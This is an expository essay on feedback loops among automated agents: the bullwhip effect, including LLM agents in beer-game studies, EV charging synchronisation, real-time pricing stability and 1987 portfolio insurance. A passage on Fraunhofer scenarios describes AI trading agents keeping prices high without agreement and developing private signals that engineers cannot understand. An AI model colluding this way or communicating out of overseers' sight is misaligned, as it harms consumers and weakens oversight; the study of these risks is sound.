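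The theorem that proves the shop's planner safe assumes independent demand. The wholesaler may have bought the same software with the same theorem, but the assumption is false for the wholesaler because the shop uses the software to plan its orders.

Sharing information partly reduces this amplification. If every firm sees what final customers buy, all four use the same forecast, and their adjustments add up instead of multiplying. Replacing *L* in the formula with the total lead time of eight weeks gives 1 + 16/5 + 128/25, or about 9.3. The amplification is still large because goods take eight weeks to pass through the chain, and every change in the forecast changes the stock needed for all eight.

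Averaging demand over a longer period reduces the amplification more. With 20 weeks of data instead of five, each firm amplifies the variance by a factor of only 1.22, and four firms that don't share information together amplify it by a factor of at least about 2.2. But the planner then takes 20 weeks to register a real change in demand fully, and its owner may run out of stock in the meantime. The owner bears that risk, while most of the benefit goes to firms further up the chain.

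### Evidence from industry

Amplification is common but not universal in US industries. *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, 2007) examined 75 industries and found it in 61 after removing seasonal variation, but in only 39 with that variation included. Many firms smooth out seasonal swings, as a toy factory does when it produces all year for Christmas. This smoothing can outweigh the amplification of less predictable changes.

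*Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect Using Two-Echelon Data* used financial accounts from 1976 to 2009 to link 5,494 US buyers and suppliers. Demand variability increased by 90% on average from one stage to the next. That ratio of 1.9 is close to the 2.12 in the example, but only by coincidence, because the accounts are quarterly and include every cause of amplification. For instance, some firms order by the truckload, so their supplier gets a large order and then nothing for weeks. The data show that amplification is widespread, but not how much of it comes from forecasting software.

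### People in the beer game

Experiments can separate the causes better. In the beer distribution game, four players run a shop, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery. Each decides only how much to order, and both orders and deliveries take time to arrive. In the classic version, customers buy four cases a week and then switch to eight.

*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) found that players of a beer distribution game turned a single change in customer demand into large, repeated swings in orders. They did not fully account for beer they had ordered but not yet received. Sterman compares this to a diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes until the first one arrives, and ends up with a table full of dinners. Most players blamed outside events for swings they had caused themselves.

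Some of that amplification might have been reasonable, because the players did not know what demand to expect. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, therefore told 11 teams of students that demand was equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 8 each week. Prices were constant, the factory had unlimited capacity and nobody had a reason to order in batches. A fixed target would have produced no amplification, but orders still varied more at each step towards the factory. A less formal trial with logistics managers gave a consistent result, so inexperience does not seem to explain the amplification.

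In a second experiment, Croson and Donohue let players on another 11 teams see all their teammates' stock levels. The players still neglected goods on order, and orders near the customer varied about as much as before. But players nearer the factory could now anticipate the orders they would receive, and their own orders became much steadier.

A supply chain simulation by Joo and colleagues suggests how much people amplify orders. A fixed-target rule passed demand on almost unchanged, with variance ratios between 1.06 and 1.19. Under a rule based on the behaviour of Sterman's players, the ratio rose from 0.75 at the retailer to 3.76 at the factory, and the chain cost more than twice as much to run. The comparison is approximate because Sterman's players had faced a different pattern of demand.

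### AI agents in the supply chain

Supply chains were among the first applications ARIA considered, and several research groups have put language models in charge of ordering in simulated supply chains. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had the models play the beer game, a supply-chain simulation. Costs in the game were up to 80% lower with their best set-up than with teams of students.

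The agents were much less reliable than this average suggests. Over 30 identical games, agents running on GPT-5 mini had a mean cost of 3,927 and a worst result of 8,644. Orders from a cheaper and steadier model, Qwen-3 4B, still varied between identical runs, even when customers bought exactly four units every week, and the differences grew towards the factory. Sharing customer demand cannot remove this variation, because demand did not cause it. Asking the model up to 100 times and taking the most common answer did not help either.

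Two other changes helped. Long and colleagues capped each agent's spending, which lowered Qwen's average cost by about 22% and its worst by 45%. They also trained one shared model on experience from all four positions, and average cost fell from 1,585 to 952. But when they trained a separate model for each position on that position's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. The best version of the shared model learned from each position's own costs too, so the benefit seems to have come from pooling experience rather than from a common goal. Independent companies would find it hard to arrange either a spending cap or shared training.

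*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) compared three small language models against fixed ordering rules in a four-firm supply chain. A rule that passed on each incoming order unchanged caused almost no amplification in normal conditions. A textbook order-up-to rule with a regularly updated forecast multiplied the variance of orders by about 6 at the retailer and 41 at the supplier, even though the retailer's planner met its own goal of filling every customer order.

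The language models often amplified more than the textbook rule, mainly because they ordered nothing for several periods and then ordered a large batch. Ordering carried no fixed cost, so they had no reason to batch. The exact figures mean little because there were only three demand sequences. When Amar repeated one game with the same model and demand, the supplier's ratio went from 8 to 134.

The newer models that Joo and colleagues tested, from Anthropic and OpenAI, did much better in normal conditions, with orders that varied less than customer demand at every stage. These agents had the true distribution of demand and instructions to minimise the cost of the whole chain, whereas each of Amar's agents had to maximise its own company's score. Real firms are closer to Amar's set-up, so better models alone may not remove the amplification.

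### Hoarding in a shortage

All of this can happen even when supply is sufficient. In a shortage, buyers have another reason to order more than they need, because suppliers often ration goods in proportion to orders. Economists call this shortage gaming.

Suppose a factory has 80 crates, two shops each need 50, and the factory divides the crates in proportion to orders. If both shops order 50, each gets 40. If one orders 100 while the other orders 50, the first gets about 53 and the second about 27. If both order 100, each still gets 40, but the factory receives orders for 200 crates when customers want only 100.

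Orders can grow this way without panic. A planner that receives only 80% of what it orders might correct for this by dividing its need by 0.8. Both shops, which need 50 crates each, then order 62.5 and receive 40, or 64%, so next time they order 78, and then 98. Each order is 1.25 times the one before. Because this loop gain is above one, orders keep growing for as long as the shortage lasts, even though each program's correction is sensible for a single shop.

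The factory could stop this by dividing its stock according to past sales. Each shop would then get 40 crates whatever it ordered, and the factory could prove this without any model of how shops behave in a crisis. But shops that know the rule have a reason to buy too much in ordinary times to build up a record.

Buyers can take stock from one another even without rationing. In the simulation by Joo and colleagues, a typhoon may close the port that supplies an importer, and all four firms in the chain receive a warning. If only the importer builds up stock, by half the expected shortage, the chain saves a little. If all four firms build up stock by the full expected shortage, the chain loses about ten times that amount, because the retailer and wholesaler draw down the importer's stock before the port closes.

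Language models made the same mistake on a larger scale. Three of the four models ordered about two to four times the extra stock called for by a rule that covered the importer's expected shortage. The warning raised average costs in all four chains, though the increase was statistically clear only for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. No chain gained on average from the warning, even when the port did close.

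Regulators face this problem with medicines. In 2009, two major manufacturers of the anaesthetic propofol recalled their products and stopped production. The only remaining supplier could not meet demand, and the United States had a national shortage. Cui, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *ShortageSim* that secrecy makes such shortages worse, because manufacturers guard their production data and hospitals cannot tell a temporary stoppage from a permanent one. Ordering did not start the propofol shortage, and the paper does not measure how much hoarding added to it. It reports that managing drug shortages costs US hospitals at least $359 million a year. Shortages also leave patients waiting longer for operations or taking less effective drugs.

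Since 2012 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required manufacturers to report possible drug shortages, and it alerts the public to current and expected ones. Cui and colleagues simulated these alerts with language models playing the regulator, the manufacturers and a single group of hospital buyers. Shortages lasted longer when the regulator made no announcements. But when it warned of possible shortages instead of waiting for confirmed ones, stockpiling rose from 7.7% to 16.9%, while total supply hardly changed. Manufacturers were too unsure of future demand to expand, but for hospitals running short was worse than overstocking. Real hospitals also compete for supplies, which the simulation left out, so early warnings could cause more hoarding in practice.

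Amplified orders affect prices more slowly. A factory whose orders swing widely needs more stock or capacity than its average sales justify, and it will try to recover the cost from its customers. When a wave of orders ends, the factory may cut its price to clear leftover stock. Chen and colleagues list such price cuts as a separate cause of the bullwhip effect, because buyers stock up while the price is low and may then order nothing for several weeks.

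## Electric cars that all charge when power is cheap

An electric car is usually parked at home for much longer than it takes to charge, so software can pick the cheapest hours of the night. Unlike inverters and stock planners, which can run for years without involving the public, car charging also depends on drivers. They choose a tariff, decide whether a company may control their charger, and sometimes press a button to charge immediately. These choices affect the local grid as much as the software does.

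### A charger with a proof

Suppose a car comes home at 6 pm, leaves at 7 am and needs 21 kWh. Its charger draws 7 kW, which the household circuit can carry, so charging takes three hours. The electricity supplier's tariff, published months ago, makes power cheap from 10 pm to 6 am and expensive at other times.

In each half-hour, the controller charges the car if power is cheap and the battery is below the owner's target. It also charges at any price if waiting another half-hour would leave too little time to reach the target. This happens when *e* is more than 7 × (*h* − ½), where *e* is the energy still needed, in kWh, and *h* is the number of hours until departure.

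The circuit is safe because the charger never draws more than 7 kW, and the battery is safe because charging stops at the target. To prove that the car is ready on time, a verifier can show by induction that *e* never exceeds 7*h*. At 6 pm, *e* is 21 and 7*h* is 91. If the car waits, the rule ensures that *e* is still at most 7*h* half an hour later. If it charges, *e* and 7*h* both fall by 3.5 in that half hour, unless the car reaches its target first. At departure *h* is zero, so no energy is missing. The cost is also as low as possible, because the charger can deliver 56 kWh during the cheap hours and the car never has to charge outside them.

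This proof stays valid however many people buy the charger, because the supplier has fixed the price in advance and the price-taker assumption is exactly true for the night. The home batteries in the earlier example broke their specification because together they moved the price. But ten such cars on one street all start charging at 10 pm, together draw 70 kW until 1 am and then stop. The street's transformer, which connects about a dozen homes to the local network, may have room for only a few chargers.

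If the cars charged four at a time, they could all finish by 5.30 am and never draw more than 28 kW in total. Every driver would pay the same as before. But waiting would not save any individual driver money, because all the cheap hours cost the same, and starting early leaves more time to deal with a fault. The chargers all respond to the same clock time, much as the German inverters all responded to the same frequency threshold.

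### Time-of-use prices in Alberta

In *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025) report a randomised field experiment on this problem in Alberta, Canada. They recruited the owners of 202 electric cars and tracked the cars' charging through an app. The owners' electricity price did not vary by time of day.

In July 2023 the researchers divided the cars at random into three groups. The 62 cars in the control group carried on as before. Owners of 70 cars received time-of-use prices, through a reward of 3.5 Canadian cents per kWh for charging at home between 10 pm and 6 am or between 10 am and 2 pm. This lowered their price in those hours by about 19%. Owners of the other 70 cars received the same reward for all home charging, but the app company could change the hours when their cars charged. Its software made sure that each car reached its owner's charging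 target by the departure time the owner had set. Drivers could override the software by pressing a "Charge Now" button, but they then lost that day's reward.

Few transformers in Alberta serve many electric cars yet, so Bailey and colleagues simulated a future in which more do. They put cars from the same group into sets of ten and treated each set as if it shared a transformer. Each day they gave each transformer a random capacity of 12 to 24 kW and subtracted the typical demand of ten homes, which left room for one to three cars to charge. They measured how far the real charging exceeded this remaining capacity.

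| Outcome | Time-of-use prices | Managed charging |
|---|---|---|
| Overload in expensive hours, against the group's earlier level | −70% | −66% |
| Overload in cheap hours, against the group's earlier level | +133% | No clear change |
| Average maximum demand, against the control group | +24% | −17% |

The managed group had no cheap hours, so the table uses the same hours for both groups. Time-of-use prices moved demand out of the early evening, as suppliers want, but created a larger peak after 10 pm. Judging by the hourly averages, total overload rose by only about a tenth, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. The main change was that more cars charged at the same time.

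To explain why this matters, Bailey and colleagues use a rule for sizing transformers that Boiteux and Stasi devised in 1964:

capacity needed = the sum over all households of (*q* + *m* × *K* × *σ*).

For each household, *q* is average demand at the peak, *σ* is how much that demand varies, and *K* is how closely it rises and falls with the neighbours' demand. The safety margin *m* is the same for every household. A car charger raises *σ* because it draws far more power than most appliances. Charging during the same cheap period raises *K*, so the street needs a larger transformer even if nobody uses more electricity.

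A transformer can carry twice its rated load for a short time, so an overload in this experiment does not mean a blackout, though frequent overloading wears the transformer out. The researchers also chose many tight limits to give the managed software enough to do. The comparison of maximum demand does not depend on those limits, so it is stronger evidence than the overloads that time-of-use prices made cars charge at the same time.

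Cars in a real neighbourhood may be more alike than cars grouped at random. When the researchers grouped similar cars together, overloads became more frequent both with and without time-of-use prices, but the prices added about as much overload as before. Charging records from 14 US cities are consistent with the experiment. Bailey and colleagues found that drivers there on time-of-use tariffs charged most at midnight, when many of those tariffs reach their lowest price.

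Hourly prices tied to the wholesale market would probably concentrate charging even more, because there would be fewer cheap hours. Setting a separate price for each street could spread charging out, but Bailey and colleagues expect customers and regulators to resist this.

### How many drivers accept managed charging

Drivers in the managed group overrode the software in only 44 of 5,743 home charging sessions, or less than 1%. But 20 cars left that group during the experiment, compared with nine from the time-of-use group and three from the control group. Nine of the 20 left after a password problem between the app and Tesla's system, which their owners may have been less willing to fix because they disliked the scheme. Even when the researchers assumed that every car that left went back to charging like one in the control group, managed charging clearly reduced evening overloads.

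All these drivers had volunteered for a charging study. Burlig, Bushnell and Rapson (2026), in *If you build it, they may not come*, instead started from nearly everyone who could join. They worked with an electricity supplier in San Mateo County, California, and randomly assigned offers among 12,174 households known to own an electric car. Some were invited to join managed charging, with monthly payments that varied by household.

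| Monthly payment | Share of invited households that joined |
|---|---|
| $0 | 1.0% |
| $5 | Just over 2% |
| $20 | Just over 4% |
| $40 | 4.6% |

The highest payment was about 15% of an average electricity bill. Households could keep it without ever letting the software manage a charge, and about a fifth of those who joined never used managed charging. When drivers did use it, it seemed to shift demand as intended, although that comparison was not randomised. Burlig and colleagues found no meaningful change in electricity use across all the invited households.

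They then simulated 173 feeders, the lines that carry power to neighbourhoods, to find how much enrolment the local network would need. They optimistically assumed that enrolled drivers always accepted control of their charging and that the control was perfect. An enrolment rate of 4.6% would prevent overloads on 56% of feeders if 5% of households bought a new home charger, but on only 9% of feeders if 25% of households bought one.

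The results of the two experiments are more consistent than they first appear. Drivers who accept managed charging rarely override it, but few accept it when a supplier simply asks. The Californian software also optimised for price and carbon emissions rather than for the local transformer, so its small effect is weak evidence about software built to protect transformers. Low enrolment would limit the effect of both kinds of software.

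*AI in Charge* (Metcalfe, Schein and colleagues, 2026) studied one of the world's largest tariffs with AI-managed charging. The tariff cut participating households' peak-hour demand by 42% and moved all of that demand to cheaper and cleaner periods, with few overrides. According to Burlig and colleagues, enrolment in that study was similarly low. The tariff follows wholesale prices in real time, so a large enough fleet of cars would move those prices, as the home batteries did.

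### A feedback loop between prices and demand

*Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) analyses what happens when suppliers pass wholesale prices directly to consumers. In most US wholesale markets, these prices change every five minutes. Before each interval, the grid operator forecasts demand and sets the price at the cost of producing the last unit needed to meet it. Consumers see the price and decide how much to use. The operator then uses their demand to forecast the next interval, so each price influences the next.

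Whether the price settles depends on how strongly buyers and sellers respond to it. Economists measure this response by price elasticity, the percentage change in quantity when the price changes by 1%. Roozbehani and colleagues prove that the market is stable if the elasticity of demand, ignoring its minus sign, is smaller than the elasticity of supply at every price.

The theorem assumes that consumers and producers take each price as given, and that the operator expects demand in the next interval to equal demand in the last. It also assumes rising production costs, no capacity limits on power lines or generators, and no energy lost in transmission. The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. In one example, where some demand does not respond to price, the market still settles even though the ratio reaches 2. Roozbehani and colleagues prove this with a more general measure of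 elasticity.

Suppose supply and demand are straight lines that cross at £50 per MWh and 5,000 MW. Each £1 rise in price increases supply by 100 MW and reduces demand by either 80 MW or 120 MW. Where the lines cross, the ratio of demand elasticity to supply elasticity equals the ratio of these slopes, so it is 0.8 or 1.2.

Suppose a disturbance raises the price to £60. With the ratio at 0.8, demand falls by 800 MW to 4,200 MW. The operator expects demand to stay there and sets the price at £42, where supply is also 4,200 MW. At £42 consumers use 5,640 MW, so the next price is £56.40.

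| Interval | Price with a ratio of 0.8 | Price with a ratio of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £60.00 | £60.00 |
| 1 | £42.00 | £38.00 |
| 2 | £56.40 | £64.40 |
| 3 | £44.88 | £32.72 |
| 4 | £54.10 | £70.74 |
| 5 | £46.72 | £25.12 |

The ratio is the loop gain of this market. At 0.8, each swing is a fifth smaller than the last, while at 1.2 each is a fifth larger and the formula gives a price below zero by the ninth interval. The swings occur because the operator always forecasts as if consumers will not react to the new price, even though everyone in the example judges their own costs correctly.

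The theorem still allows large fluctuations in price and supply when the ratio is just below one. If small random disturbances keep arriving, its upper limit on these fluctuations grows in proportion to 1/(1 − ratio), which is 2 at a ratio of 0.5, 5 at 0.8 and 20 at 0.95. In one simulated day with very responsive demand, Roozbehani and colleagues found that prices were about 51 times as volatile as without real-time pricing. They chose the simulation's numbers to illustrate the theory rather than to match a real market.

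Better forecasting helps only to a limited extent. In simulations, forecasts based on a weighted combination of past demand could not steady the market from every starting point once the ratio exceeded about 1.05, although they could steady it near the balance point at ratios up to about 3. An operator that knew in advance how much consumers would buy at each price could go straight to £50, but households do not normally submit that information.

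### How automation raises the ratio

Without automation, demand responds weakly to price because most people don't check the price of electricity every five minutes, whereas a charger can. Roozbehani and colleagues therefore expect new storage and automatic control of appliances to make demand more elastic, which would raise the ratio.

Suppose that, in the market above, only cars respond to the price. Each car stops charging above its own price limit, and the limits are spread evenly between £40 and £60. A fleet of 229,000 cars at 7 kW each can draw about 1,600 MW, so each £1 rise in the price within that range stops 80 MW of charging, and the ratio is 0.8. With 343,000 cars, each £1 rise stops 120 MW and the ratio is 1.2. The larger fleet makes the market unstable, even though each charger works the same way as before.

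A real fleet can move the price only so far, because at most it can go from all charging to none. With 343,000 cars, the price would alternate between £38 and £62 for as long as the cars were plugged in and had room in their batteries. If every car had the same limit, as the home batteries did, even a small fleet would make the price alternate. Spreading out the limits reduces the ratio, much as staggered frequency thresholds protected the German grid.

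Stronger responses to price are sometimes better. Roozbehani and colleagues left sudden changes in generation out of their model, and they note that responsive demand may be valuable when supply is very uncertain. If the wind drops, a grid operator wants cars to stop charging. The difficulty is getting cars to do this without making them overreact to every small change in price.

Cars also differ from the consumers in this theorem because they have deadlines. A driver who avoids a high price at 11 pm still needs the energy by morning. In *Stability Analysis of Wholesale Electricity Markets under Dynamic Consumption Models*, Zhou, Roozbehani and colleagues (2016) studied consumers who can postpone their use but dislike falling behind and must catch up by a deadline. They first worked out the cheapest plan for a consumer who takes prices as given, then put a simplified version of that plan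 into a market where demand sets the price.

With quadratic costs, each price differs from the balance price by an amount *x* that follows the equation

*x*ₜ = −*r* × *x*ₜ₋₁ + *r* × *x*ₜ₋₂,

where *r* is again the response of demand divided by the response of supply. The second term is there because postponed demand comes back. If the price is £10 too high in one interval and £10 too low in the next, the low price attracts extra buying and the purchases postponed from the first interval arrive as well. Together they push the next price up by 20*r* pounds. The swings therefore die out only if *r* is below one half. A ratio of 0.8, which was safe in the simpler market, is unstable here.

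Zhou and colleagues also raised the limit by adding a penalty for using more or less electricity than the consumer had planned, which makes consumers react less abruptly. The limit then becomes ½ + *ρ*/*γ*, where *ρ* is the weight on this penalty and *γ* is the weight on the cost of being behind. For a ratio of 0.8 to be stable, *ρ* must be more than 0.3 times *γ*. A manufacturer could program this penalty into every charger, but an owner who removed it would save a little money at everyone else's expense.

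### Coordinating devices with learning agents

Central control avoids these loops by planning all the charging together, as the managed software did in Alberta. This becomes difficult with millions of cars, heat pumps and batteries, because one computer would have to communicate with all of them and solve a very large scheduling problem. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes a project to coordinate them instead through multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many separate programs learn by trial and error while affecting one another. The project is on the applied side of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. According to its page, the method lacks safety guarantees, which keeps grid operators from adopting it.

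The SAGEflex team plans a set of test problems, a platform for training and comparing the agents, and a link to ARIA's "gatekeeper" approach, which is meant to let AI act only within verified limits. One of its first results is a training method described in *GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026). Each device has its own neural network, uses only what it can observe locally, and does not communicate with the others while operating. During training, a model of the electricity network calculates how the devices' combined actions affect voltages and power flows, an effect that the proof for the single charger left out. Training against a limit makes breaches less likely but does not prove that none will occur.

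The effect of a shared limit depends on whether it applies to average or peak use. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) describes agents that manage solar panels and batteries in a group of buildings. Each agent minimises its own building's costs, and together they must keep average use of the grid below a threshold. This kind of limit still allows high peaks. The ten cars on the street use 210 kWh a day, an average of less than 9 kW, so they would satisfy an average limit of 25 kW even while drawing 70 kW at 10 pm.

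*Safe Decentralized Operation of EV Virtual Power Plant with Limited Network Visibility* (2026) describes another simulation, in which learning agents charged a fleet of cars while seeing only part of the network. The best method cut voltage violations by about 45% and energy costs by up to 10.7% compared with other learning methods. This would help an operator, but because some violations remained, the method would still fail verification against a specification that allowed none.

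### Scenarios for a grid full of trading agents

Agents that trade electricity for households and companies could interact in less obvious ways. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, describes several scenarios for a grid with such agents. The scenarios are constructed from earlier research, and nobody has observed them in a grid run by AI agents.

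In the first scenario, trading programs buy when the forecast for renewable energy is favourable. Their purchases raise the price slightly, and other programs that follow price trends buy too. Trade publications then report the rise, which brings in more buyers until the price no longer reflects the cost of generation and may suddenly collapse. A short period of imitation could be enough to cause this, and Darius and colleagues don't assume that capable agents would follow a trend forever. In other scenarios, pricing programs keep prices high without an agreement, or a mixture of trend-followers, traders who bet against trends, and manipulators produces repeated price bubbles.

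In the most elaborate scenario, agents learn to send each other signals. These signals could make coordination more efficient, but engineers might not understand them. A change in conditions could then break the coordination without warning, or an attacker could learn the signals and send false ones. Agents trained with GradMAP would not face this particular danger because they send no messages.

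The scenarios are useful for deciding what to test, but they contain no estimate of how likely any of these outcomes is. The case for worrying about synchronised charging is much stronger, because such charging needs only ordinary timers and a period when electricity is cheap for many drivers at once, and the Alberta experiment measured it with real drivers.

### The human numbers that a proof needs

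A proof that the ten cars on the street won't overload their transformer depends on how many owners enrol in managed charging. Suppose the transformer has room for three chargers, or 21 kW, all night. A cautious model must assume that any car outside the scheme could charge at any time. Four such cars could overload the transformer, so at least seven of the ten owners must enrol. At the Californian enrolment rate of 4.6%, the expected number of enrolled owners is less than one.

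If all ten enrol, overrides become the main risk. In Alberta, drivers overrode 0.77% of sessions. If ten drivers did so independently at that rate, the chance of four or more overrides on the same night would be less than one in a million. A verifier could accept that bound, but independence is doubtful because all ten drivers may want a full battery before a storm or a holiday weekend. The average override rate on ordinary nights is a poor guide to the risk on those nights.

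The software could refuse some of those requests, but then some cars might not be ready by the promised time. When the Alberta software could not both charge the cars on time and keep the simulated transformer within its limit, it let the transformer overload. An engineer writing a specification for the whole street would have to state explicitly which requirement takes priority.

The market becomes unstable when demand reacts too strongly to price, so price responsiveness needs an upper limit. Measurements of responsiveness from one setting may not apply in another. Bernard, Hackett and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Dynamic Prices on Electric Vehicle Public Charging Demand*, found that a 15% price cut on a charging app raised use by 30%, and a 40% cut raised it by 117%. About half of the increase came from drivers switching between apps, so total demand rose less than use of the app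 did. In San Mateo County, Burlig and colleagues offered some households a wider price gap between cheap and expensive hours. Only 3% to 4% accepted, and the offers had no detectable effect on electricity use.

Engineers could set the upper limit on how strongly automated chargers respond to price. A rule might require each charger to change its power gradually as the price changes, and a grid operator could count the chargers in use. The rule and the count would together give a limit for the whole fleet, without a theory of how drivers think. Engineers would still have to measure the limit for the rest of demand, with some allowance for error.

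Enrolment is harder to guarantee because it depends on consent, but how a supplier asks can affect how many people agree. In Alberta, the researchers enrolled volunteers in managed charging by default and let them leave. Excluding the nine cars with password problems, 11 of 61 left, so 82% stayed. That would meet the requirement of seven cars in ten, though only among people who had already joined a study. Burlig and colleagues suggest that regulators could require owners to register home chargers, which would let utilities make managed charging the default for everyone.

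## Hedging programs that sell into a falling market

When electricity becomes more expensive, automated chargers use less of it, which pushes the price back down, sometimes too far. Some investment programs instead sell shares after prices fall and buy after they rise, which pushes prices further in the same direction.

The best-known example is portfolio insurance, which many US pension funds used in the 1980s. A fund wanted to gain when shares rose but keep its total value above a chosen floor. It could have bought a put option, which lets the owner sell at a fixed price on a later date. But economists had shown in the 1970s that, under certain assumptions, a trader can reproduce an option's payoff by moving money between shares and cash according to a formula. Vendors sold programs that did this, and the guarantee to each fund rested on a theorem about an idealised market.

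### A floor with a theorem behind it

The simplest version is constant-proportion portfolio insurance. The cushion is the fund's value minus its floor, and the program always holds *m* times the cushion in shares and the rest in cash.

Suppose a fund is worth 100, its floor is 80 and *m* is 4. The cushion is 20, so the program holds 4 × 20 = 80 in shares and 20 in cash. If share prices fall by 5%, the shares are worth 76, the fund is worth 96 and the cushion shrinks to 16. The program may now hold only 4 × 16 = 64 in shares, so it sells 12.

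The proof that the floor holds is short. If the price falls by a fraction *d* before the next trade, the fund loses *d* × *m* × cushion, and

new cushion = old cushion × (1 − *m* × *d*).

This is never negative as long as *d* is at most 1/*m*. With *m* at 4, the fund can survive any fall of up to 25% between trades. Trading only swaps shares for cash at the market price, so it leaves the cushion unchanged. By induction, a fund that starts above its floor never drops below it. A program that trades several times a day seems very unlikely to fall below its floor, since the stock market hardly ever falls by 25% in a few hours.

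### When the sales move the price

The proof assumes that the fund's sales don't affect *d*. If many funds run the same program, *d* depends partly on their combined sales.

After a fall of *d*, the program sells a fraction (*m* − 1) × *d* of its shares. In the example this is 3 × 5%, or 15% of 80, which is the 12 above. Let *s* be the share of the whole stock market that such programs hold, and suppose that selling 1% of the market lowers its price by *k*%. A fall of *d* then leads to sales that cause a further fall of *k* × *s* × (*m* − 1) × *d*. The loop gain is

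*g* = *k* × *s* × (*m* − 1).

The further fall triggers more sales, which cause another fall, and so on. If *g* is below one, the total is

*d* + *gd* + *g*²*d* + … = *d* / (1 − *g*).

Suppose the programs hold 5% of the market, and *m* and *k* are both 4. The loop gain is 4 × 0.05 × 3 = 0.6. A first fall of 5% leads to further falls of 3%, 1.8% and so on, totaling 12.5%. If the programs hold 9% of the market, the loop gain is 1.08 and each fall is larger than the one before.

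The formula is accurate only for small falls. In a large fall, the programs gradually run out of shares to sell, which lowers *s*, but buyers may also become afraid to buy, which raises *k*.

The floor can now fail even though every program follows its rule. With a loop gain of 0.6, an initial fall of 10% grows to 25%. If that happens while a fund's own orders are stuck in a queue, the fund loses its whole cushion. A vendor who chose *m* from past prices would have relied on data from a market in which few funds used the program.

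### October 1987

On Wednesday 14 October 1987, the US government reported a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than investors had expected. The same day, members of Congress filed a bill to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers. Share prices fell, and the insurance programs began to sell. By the close on Monday 19 October, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, had lost 31% in four trading days. It fell 22.6% on the Monday alone, compared with 12.8% on the worst day of the 1929 crash.

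President Reagan appointed a commission under Nicholas Brady to find out why. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), usually called the Brady Commission, reported that portfolio insurers managed between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares, more than four times as much as at the start of the year. Pension managers who bought this insurance typically put more money into shares as the market rose, because they expected to get out quickly if it fell.

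Most insurers traded index futures, which are contracts on the future value of a basket of shares, because these were quicker and cheaper to trade than the shares. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold shares, so the selling soon spread to the stock exchange.

| Day | Insurers' futures sales | Share of identified futures sales, market makers excluded | Change in the Dow |
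|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 14 October | $0.5 billion | 14% | −95 points |
| Thursday 15 October | $1.0 billion | 19% | −57 |
| Friday 16 October | $2.1 billion | 26% | −108 |
| Monday 19 October | $4.0 billion | 43% | −508 |
| Tuesday 20 October | $2.8 billion | 38% | +102 |

On the Monday, three insurers also sold just under $2 billion of shares directly, out of almost $21 billion sold on the New York Stock Exchange. The table can't show how much of the fall the programs caused, because they sell more whenever the market falls, whatever the reason.

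The insurers were also behind schedule. By Friday evening, their formulas required sales of at least $12 billion, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend, one vendor told a client to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. Other traders could work out that such orders were coming, and some sold first, hoping to buy back more cheaply. The Task Force estimated that the formulas required sales of $20 billion to $30 billion over the whole episode, far more than the insurers managed. Many insurers could not sell in time to prevent substantial breaches of their clients' floors, according to *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets* (Jacobs, 1997), an extract from a fund manager's book on the crash.

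Tuesday's trading came close to an experiment on the effect of the insurers' selling. Between 10 am and 12.15 pm, while insurers were still selling, the futures price fell by 27%. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange then suspended futures trading, which shut out most of the insurers, and the Dow rose by 125 points in 45 minutes. When futures trading resumed, the insurers sold again and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. The timing suggests that their selling helped push prices down. But stopping the programs was not the suspension's only effect. It also took the futures price off traders' screens, and that price had been so low that it was scaring off buyers of shares. The market recovered that afternoon after large companies announced that they would buy back their own shares.

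### The dispute over how much the programs caused

The Task Force blamed the news for starting the fall and a small number of institutions, chiefly portfolio insurers and a few mutual funds, for making it so steep. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 1988), which regulates futures, disagreed. It concluded that the theory of a downward price spiral driven by portfolio insurance and arbitrage described at most a brief adjustment between the two markets that "results from, rather than causes, an overall change in the equilibrium price level".

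Prices abroad gave the sceptics some support. London's index was down 10% by midday on Monday, before the New York Stock Exchange opened. But a few US mutual funds had been selling American shares in London that morning to get ahead of the rush.

Much of the disagreement is about *k*, the effect of sales on the price. The Task Force reported that a typical program sold more than 20% of its portfolio after a 10% fall, so its *m* was about 3. A loss of $1 trillion in a 31% fall implies a market worth about $3.2 trillion, so the $60 billion of insured shares was a little under 2% of it. On these figures, the loop gain is about 0.04 × *k*. Many economists thought that *k* was about 1 or less, in which case the programs could hardly have mattered, because they would have turned a 10% fall into one of at most about 10.4%.

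*Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2023) collects several arguments of this kind. Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, the academics most closely associated with portfolio insurance, pointed out in 1988 that the insurers' sales on 19 October 1987 came to 0.2% of the value of the US stock market. *k* would have to be 100 for sales of that size to lower prices by 20%. Michael Brennan and Eduardo Schwartz calculated that the insurers' sales should have had about a hundredth of the observed effect.

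Kyle and Obizhaeva think these estimates are wrong because they extrapolate from single shares to the whole market by calendar time. Large trades arrive much faster in index futures than in a less liquid share, and they calculate that one day in the futures market is equivalent to about 225 days in such a share. Selling 5% of a day's volume in futures is therefore like selling 5% of the volume in one share every day for 225 days. They fitted their model to about 400,000 share orders from 2001 to 2005 and applied it to 1987. It predicts that the insurers' sales would cause a 17% fall, while the futures market fell 32%. The predicted fall implies a *k* of about 27, and a loop gain of about one if the programs had sold everything their formulas required.

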